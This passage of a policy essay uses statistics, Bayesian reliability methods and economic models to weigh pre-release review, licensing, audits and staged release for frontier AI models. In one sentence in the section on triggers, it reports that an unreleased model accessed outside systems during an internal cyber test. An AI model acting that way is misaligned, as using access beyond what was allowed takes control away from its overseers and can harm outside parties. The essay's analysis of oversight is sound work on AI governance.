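| 106 | 2.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,497 | 0.2% |

If developers released 20 frontier models a year, testing 299 models would take 15 years, and by then the oldest results would be weak evidence about the newest models. One way to allow for this is to halve the weight of a result for every ten models that follow it. Forty models without a failure would then count as only 14, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to 19%. A longer record would barely help, because even an endless one would count as fewer than 15 models and leave the bound above 18%. To show a rate below 1%, a regulator would have to believe that a result keeps half its value for more than 200 models.

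Nobody has measured how quickly evidence about AI models goes out of date, so the figure of ten is only illustrative. A calculation for self-driving cars suggests that evidence can lose much of its value even when little changes. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Even with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car stays the same in their example, whereas every new AI model is a different system.

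The bounds also assume that the models are independent and that tests catch every dangerous one. If the correlation between models is 0.1, 40 models count as about eight independent ones, and the bound is 31%. If the models are independent but the tests catch only 60% of dangerous ones, the bound is 12%.

### Two analysts with the same data

In a Bayesian analysis, the answer also depends on the prior, as it does for drugs. One analyst might consider every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Another might think the rate is equally likely to be 0.1%, because safeguards nearly always work, or 10%, because developers share a blind spot. The table shows the probability each would assign to the next model being dangerous.

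| Prior | Before any tests | After 14 clean models | After 40 clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 50% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Either 0.1% or 10% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 0.25% |

After 40 clean models, the two analysts' estimates differ tenfold, but both would choose the one-month test from the earlier comparison. If older models are given less weight, so that the 40 count as only 14, the first analyst would choose licensing and the second would still choose the test. Both priors are defensible, and we can't tell from the data which is better.

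### The worst prior that fits what is known

In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert states only the beliefs they can defend, instead of a full prior. The analyst then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, partly in response to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software that shuts the reactor down was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, and regulators accepted the software on that basis. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident of one in 10,000 could safely treat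 one in 1,000 as true.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Suppose an expert is confident that the probability of failure is at most *y*, with a doubt of *x*. The worst prior that fits puts all the confidence exactly at *y* and all the doubt on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

*x* + *y* − *xy*

To treat one in 1,000 as true, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000. Few experts could defend that.

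The method becomes less severe once tests begin, because a system that always fails could not pass any. The worst-case prior then assigns the doubt to an unreliable system that still had a fair chance of passing the tests so far. In one of the paper's examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 2,000. The worst-case chance of failure falls from about 1% before testing to 0.057% after 50 successful demands.

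A regulator could use the same method to estimate the share of models that are dangerous by treating each model as one demand. The table below gives the worst-case chance that the next model is dangerous, for a regulator who starts with some confidence that this share is at most 2%.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 2% | Before any tests | After 14 clean models | After 40 clean models |
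|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 12% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Every row is above the 2.8% licensing cut-off before any tests and below it after 40 clean models. A modest record can therefore change the decision if the regulator can justify the initial confidence. But no record, however long, brings the worst case below 2%, because the regulator has not specified how likely lower rates are. Bishop and colleagues show that adding even a small initial probability of perfection removes this floor.

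Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the method is conservative only relative to the beliefs that go into it. The analyst who considered every rate equally likely, and so began with only 2% confidence in a rate of 2% or less, put the chance at 6.3% after 14 clean models. That is higher than any "worst case" in that column. Salako and Muhammad also note that small departures from independence between trials can change the results significantly, which is a serious problem for models from the same family.

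*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) examines how much a developer's earlier products reveal about its next one, a question closer to the one an AI regulator faces. In a deliberately simple example, an assessor starts out 95% confident that the developer's process produces fault-free software at least 90% of the time.

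| Earlier products | Tests passed by each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

The extra tests add nothing because a faulty product in this example fails once in 1,000 tests, so 10,000 tests would already expose nearly every faulty product. Testing more products helps a lot, but no AI company has 50 comparable frontier models. The assessor in these examples also had to state a second belief, about the chance that the process succeeds at least 99% of the time. With only the first belief, the assessor could learn nothing under the worst prior.

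### Harms that nobody has listed

All these calculations assume that testers know what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that they do with frontier AI. They draw on the economist Frank Knight, who described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. They argue that with AI, people may not even be able to list all the possible events.

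The risks of AI are harder to anticipate than those of drugs. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers know how to measure liver damage, how often to expect it and what it does to patients. A drug can still cause a surprising injury, but regulators know where to look for most of the risk. Banks before the 2008 financial crisis are a closer parallel to AI. Regulators had run stress tests on them, but had not imagined a fall in house prices severe enough to matter.

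This objection is strongest against the bounds from clean records. Forty models that pass tests for hacking and biological weapons provide no bound on a harm that neither test measures. The objection is weaker for harms that testers have identified. An official who declines to estimate the chance of those harms still has to choose a default, and under the decision rule, any default makes sense only for some range of probabilities.

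### Choosing without a single probability

Some decision rules need only a range of possible failure rates. The simplest is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the rate in the earlier comparison could be anything up to 100%, the worst outcome with no review is as bad as 1,000 months of delay. The figure is 501 months with the one-month test, 112 with licensing and 120 with a ten-year ban, so licensing narrowly wins. But if the imagined harm rises from 1,000 months to 1,100, the ban wins. Since people can always imagine something worse, this rule tends towards prohibition. Carpenter and Ezell warn against it for that reason. They add that anyone who imagines a disaster should also consider how people would respond to it.

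A better rule limits regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best option in hindsight. The next table uses failure rates from 0 to 7%, the range left after 40 models without a failure, and gives losses in months of delay per model.

| Option | Cost if no models are dangerous | Cost if 7% are | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 70 | 51 |
| One-month test | 1 | 36 | 17 |
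| Licensing | 12 | 19 | 12 |

Licensing has the smallest regret here. After 51 clean models, the upper end of the range falls below about 5.8%, and the one-month test then has the smallest regret. But if old results lose half their weight every ten models, the upper end never falls that low, and licensing always has the smallest regret. The choice of rule then depends more on how quickly officials think evidence becomes outdated than on the tests.

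Ranges of probability can also show when more evidence is unnecessary. The one-month test is best for any rate between 0.5% and 2%, so people who agree that the rate is in that range don't need to settle the exact figure. Salako and Muhammad distinguish this approach from conservative inference, in which an analyst checks only whether the worst answer is acceptable. An analyst who works with ranges instead looks at the gap between the best and worst answers to see how much the unknowns matter.

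Neither approach helps with harms missing from the list. Safety cases might help a little, because they require a developer to argue openly, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Critics can then look for hazards that the developer overlooked. British nuclear regulators also require an independent team to check the finished software, which reduces reliance on the developer to foresee every hazard.

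OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

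Starting before release is an advantage, since some of OpenAI's worst incidents happened during internal testing. But the company both writes the documents and decides whether they are good enough. So far these are guidelines for safety cases, and outsiders can't yet treat them as proof that a model is safe.

A careful safety case can also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, and argue that risk estimates should include the chance of a mistaken argument. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in 10,000. If one in 100 such safety cases contains a serious error, and the chance of disaster is one in ten when it does, the overall chance is about 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the flawed cases. Finding out how often safety cases are wrong would be more useful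 than refining the number in any one of them.

### Rules that can change with the evidence

A regulator who doesn't know the failure rate can choose rules that reveal more about it, or that do less damage if the estimate is wrong. The table compares six such rules.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Tighten if | Loosen if | If the rate jumps between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review above a capability trigger | Reviewing every model takes too long | Dangerous models appear below the trigger | Full reviews keep finding nothing | Copes if the screening test still works |
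| Random audits below the trigger | Nobody checks the other models | An audit finds a dangerous model | Audits stay clean across many developers | Probably detects a large jump, but late |
| Staged release | Some harms appear only in use | A serious incident occurs at an early stage | Use stays clean long enough for slow reports to arrive | Fewer people are exposed, but one user may be enough |
| Comparison with an earlier model | Old evidence would go to waste | The new model is much better at dangerous tasks | Differences are small and the old record is long | Carries the old, lower rate forward |
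| Incident reporting | Nobody thought to test for the harm | Incidents per task rise, or a new kind appears | Incidents per task fall and audits confirm the reports | Raises the alarm only after harm |
| Scheduled revision of thresholds | Thresholds go out of date | Models cross them sooner than expected | Models above them prove harmless | The old threshold applies until the next revision |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safety requirements to a model's capabilities. If a model reaches the High level, the company must reduce the risks sufficiently before release. At the Critical level, it must also do so during development. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on capability too.

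A trigger can lead to much smaller losses than one rule for everyone. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and a quick screen flags 90% of them along with 10% of sound models. About 16% of the flagged models are dangerous, compared with 0.2% of the rest. If only the flagged models go through licensing, the average loss per model is equivalent to about 5 months of delay, compared with 11 months if every model takes the one-month test and 14 if every model is licensed.

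If the failure rate jumps to 10%, the trigger still results in a slightly smaller loss than licensing everyone, because the screen sends more models to review without any change in the rules. The greater danger is a model with a harmful ability that the screen does not measure. If the screen catches only half of dangerous models, the loss at a 2% failure rate rises to 12 months, which is more than under the one-month test.

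Random audits can expose that problem. Suppose developers release 200 models a year below the trigger and auditors test 20 of them at random. If four of the 200 are dangerous, the auditors have a 35% chance of testing at least one. If 20 are dangerous, the chance is 89%. Finding no dangerous models in a year would be weak evidence of safety, since the share of dangerous models could still be about 14%, but audits would probably reveal a big change. Unlike voluntary testing, random audits also prevent developers from holding back the models that worry them.

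Companies may update their own triggers too slowly. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The incident forced the revision before any regular review did.

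**Staged release.** Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, show how to decide how fast a release should grow. Proving that a self-driving car is as safe as an average American driver would take 275 million miles without a death. It would still take 69 million if testers began with 90% confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than the average driver. They therefore propose a smaller claim, that nothing will go wrong over a limited amount of further use. They call the amount of use for which that claim holds the "confidence horizon", and each period of safe operation extends it.

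The horizon gets shorter as use of the model grows. If officials are confident enough in a model to allow another million conversations, the horizon lasts ten days at 100,000 conversations a day and one day at a million. Without any prior confidence in the model, progress would be very slow. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to aircraft software, a model that has had a million conversations without a failure has a 90% chance of getting through another 111,000 without one.

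A small first stage will also miss rare harms. If one user in a million would cause a disaster, a release to 10,000 people has a 1% chance of including such a user. Staging works best for frequent, reversible harms, and poorly for open models, which developers can't recall.

**Comparison with an earlier model.** Regulators can save time by asking whether a new model is at least as safe as an old one, as the FDA does with 510(k) devices. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what such a comparison can prove. If the old system fails on 1% of demands and an assessor is certain that the new one is no worse, the new system's chance of failing on a demand is at most 1%. If the assessor is only 90% confident, that maximum rises to almost 11%, because there is a 10% chance that the new system is worse, and it might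 then fail on every demand.

They also found that an assessor shouldn't use beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one, even if the new one is certainly no worse. For example, the old system might have had an even chance of being perfect or of failing half the time, while the new one has an even chance of being perfect or of failing one time in ten. After ten clean tests, the old prior implies a 0.05% chance that the new system will fail on the next demand, but the correct figure is 2.6%. Ten tests would almost certainly expose a system that fails half the time, but one that fails a tenth of the time often passes them all. Partial improvements can therefore make the remaining faults harder to find, and AI developers could create the same problem by fixing the most obvious bad behaviour.

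**Incident reports and revision dates.** Incident reporting is the only rule in the table that can reveal a harm nobody imagined. Suppose officials receive an average of four serious reports a month and investigate after any month with nine or more. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every four years. If the underlying rate doubled, the chance of an investigation within two months would be 65%, not counting delays in reporting. Carpenter and Ezell caution that standard reporting systems for medicine took decades to develop.

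Revision dates matter most when the failure rate is rising steadily. A rate that starts at 1% and doubles every six months passes the 2.8% cut-off for licensing after about nine months. An annual review would come three months too late, while officials meeting quarterly would find a rate of 1.4% at their first review. OpenAI's success rate on the hardest British cyber test jumped within ten weeks, too fast for any practical schedule, so officials also need the power to revise a threshold as soon as a model unexpectedly crosses it.

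In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to agree safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. Carpenter and Ezell also favour learning from lighter rules first. They note that US drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products from the market but not to block them beforehand. But they concede that this gradual approach could fail badly if the most severe AI risks arrive before regulators have learned enough. A schedule should also allow rules to be loosened, because a threshold set when the failure rate is unknown could stay in force after the danger has passed.

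### The cost of delay

Critics of pre-release review have a strong case when models improve quickly. A drug may be useful for decades, so a year's delay loses a small part of its benefits, but a frontier model may have a better successor within months. If the value of the best model doubles every year and every model waits a year for approval, users will always have half the value they could have. Some of that loss could be medical discoveries or better tools for repairing insecure software. OpenAI describes the present as a brief "defender's window" in which AI can help people fix weaknesses before attackers find them, and delaying a model that is good at hacking also delays that work.

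Under the decision rule, a review costs more than it saves when the failure rate is below:

length of the review / (share of dangerous models it catches × harm from releasing one)

The length and the harm are both measured in months of delay. The table assumes that the alternative is release without review and that the review catches 90% of dangerous models.

| Harm from releasing a dangerous model | Year-long review loses below | Three-month review loses below |
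|---|---|---|
| 100 months of delay | 13% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 months | 1.3% | 0.33% |
| 10,000 months | 0.13% | 0.03% |

Delay is therefore a strong argument against review when the possible harms are moderate and reviews are slow. If a model could cause a catastrophe and the review is quick, delay justifies skipping the review only when dangerous models are very rare.

The break-even failure rate is lower when people already have a model that provides some of the same benefits. Suppose a new model would bring $1 billion of benefits a month, but an older model already provides $800 million of that. A month's delay then costs $200 million, so a $1 trillion disaster equals 5,000 months of delay rather than 1,000, and the break-even rate for a year-long review falls from 1.3% to 0.27%. Competition can raise the break-even rate. If another developer will soon release an equally dangerous model,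 blocking this one prevents only part of the harm. If it prevents a tenth, the rate rises from 1.3% to 13%.

Review also favours large firms. A $20 million review would take 40% of a year's revenue from a company that brings in $50 million, but only 0.1% from one that brings in $20 billion. Carpenter and Ezell expect smaller organisations to have more trouble with rigorous testing and reporting. Governments could pay for the tests or exempt small firms, but an exemption would be dangerous if a small firm found a cheap way to build a powerful model.

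The harm from political misuse is harder to estimate. If officials held up one approval in ten for an extra year to punish a company, the average delay would rise by only 1.2 months. That average understates the harm, because every other developer would then have a reason to please the officials. If the loss of competition and the risk of misuse together doubled the cost of a year-long review, its break-even rate in the middle row would rise from 1.3% to 2.7%.

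These are good reasons to keep reviews short and reserve them for the models most likely to be dangerous, but they don't show that the failure rate is low enough to do without review. In the middle row of the table, it would take 224 models with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.3%. Supporters of year-long reviews have the same difficulty showing that the rate is higher, so for now both sides rely on their priors.

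### What economists recommend while society learns

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast to adopt a technology whose harms become clearer over time. It finds that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up. Firms adopt too fast if they don't bear all the damage they cause. Faster progress is usually seen as a reason not to delay, but if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, it is a reason to adopt more slowly. A uniform rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes one remedy, a tax combined with limits that keep the technology to low-risk sectors at first.

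Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Under that assumption, faster adoption reveals the harms sooner, so society can react. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

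That assumption determines whether a smaller release reduces harm. Suppose a model does harm in proportion to its use, and a full release would reveal the problem in a month. If discovery depends only on the amount of use, a release to a tenth of the users takes ten months to reveal the problem. The total harm is the same, and most people have waited ten months for no benefit. But if investigators need a month whatever the scale, the smaller release does a tenth of the harm. Gans's argument therefore fits diffuse social harms better than hacking or biological weapons, where testers can partly measure the danger before release and a single user could cause a disaster.

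*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from a technology's use and from the passage of time. The regulator caps how far a company can expand the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as information arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much it stands to gain. Under their technical assumptions, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This supports releasing technology in stages that depend on evidence instead of a fixed timetable.

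In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a choice between releasing a system immediately and first testing it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After the test, the regulator either releases the system or withdraws it. They find that this approach can achieve the best outcome for society, while a tax on expected harm cannot, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes.

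Regulators still need an initial estimate of the danger when they use a speed limit or a sandbox. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee holds even if the regulator is ignorant about the company, but their model assumes that both start with the same estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful. A regulator whose initial estimate is too low would set the first cap too high, and if the technology can't be reversed, later evidence would arrive too late to correct the mistake.
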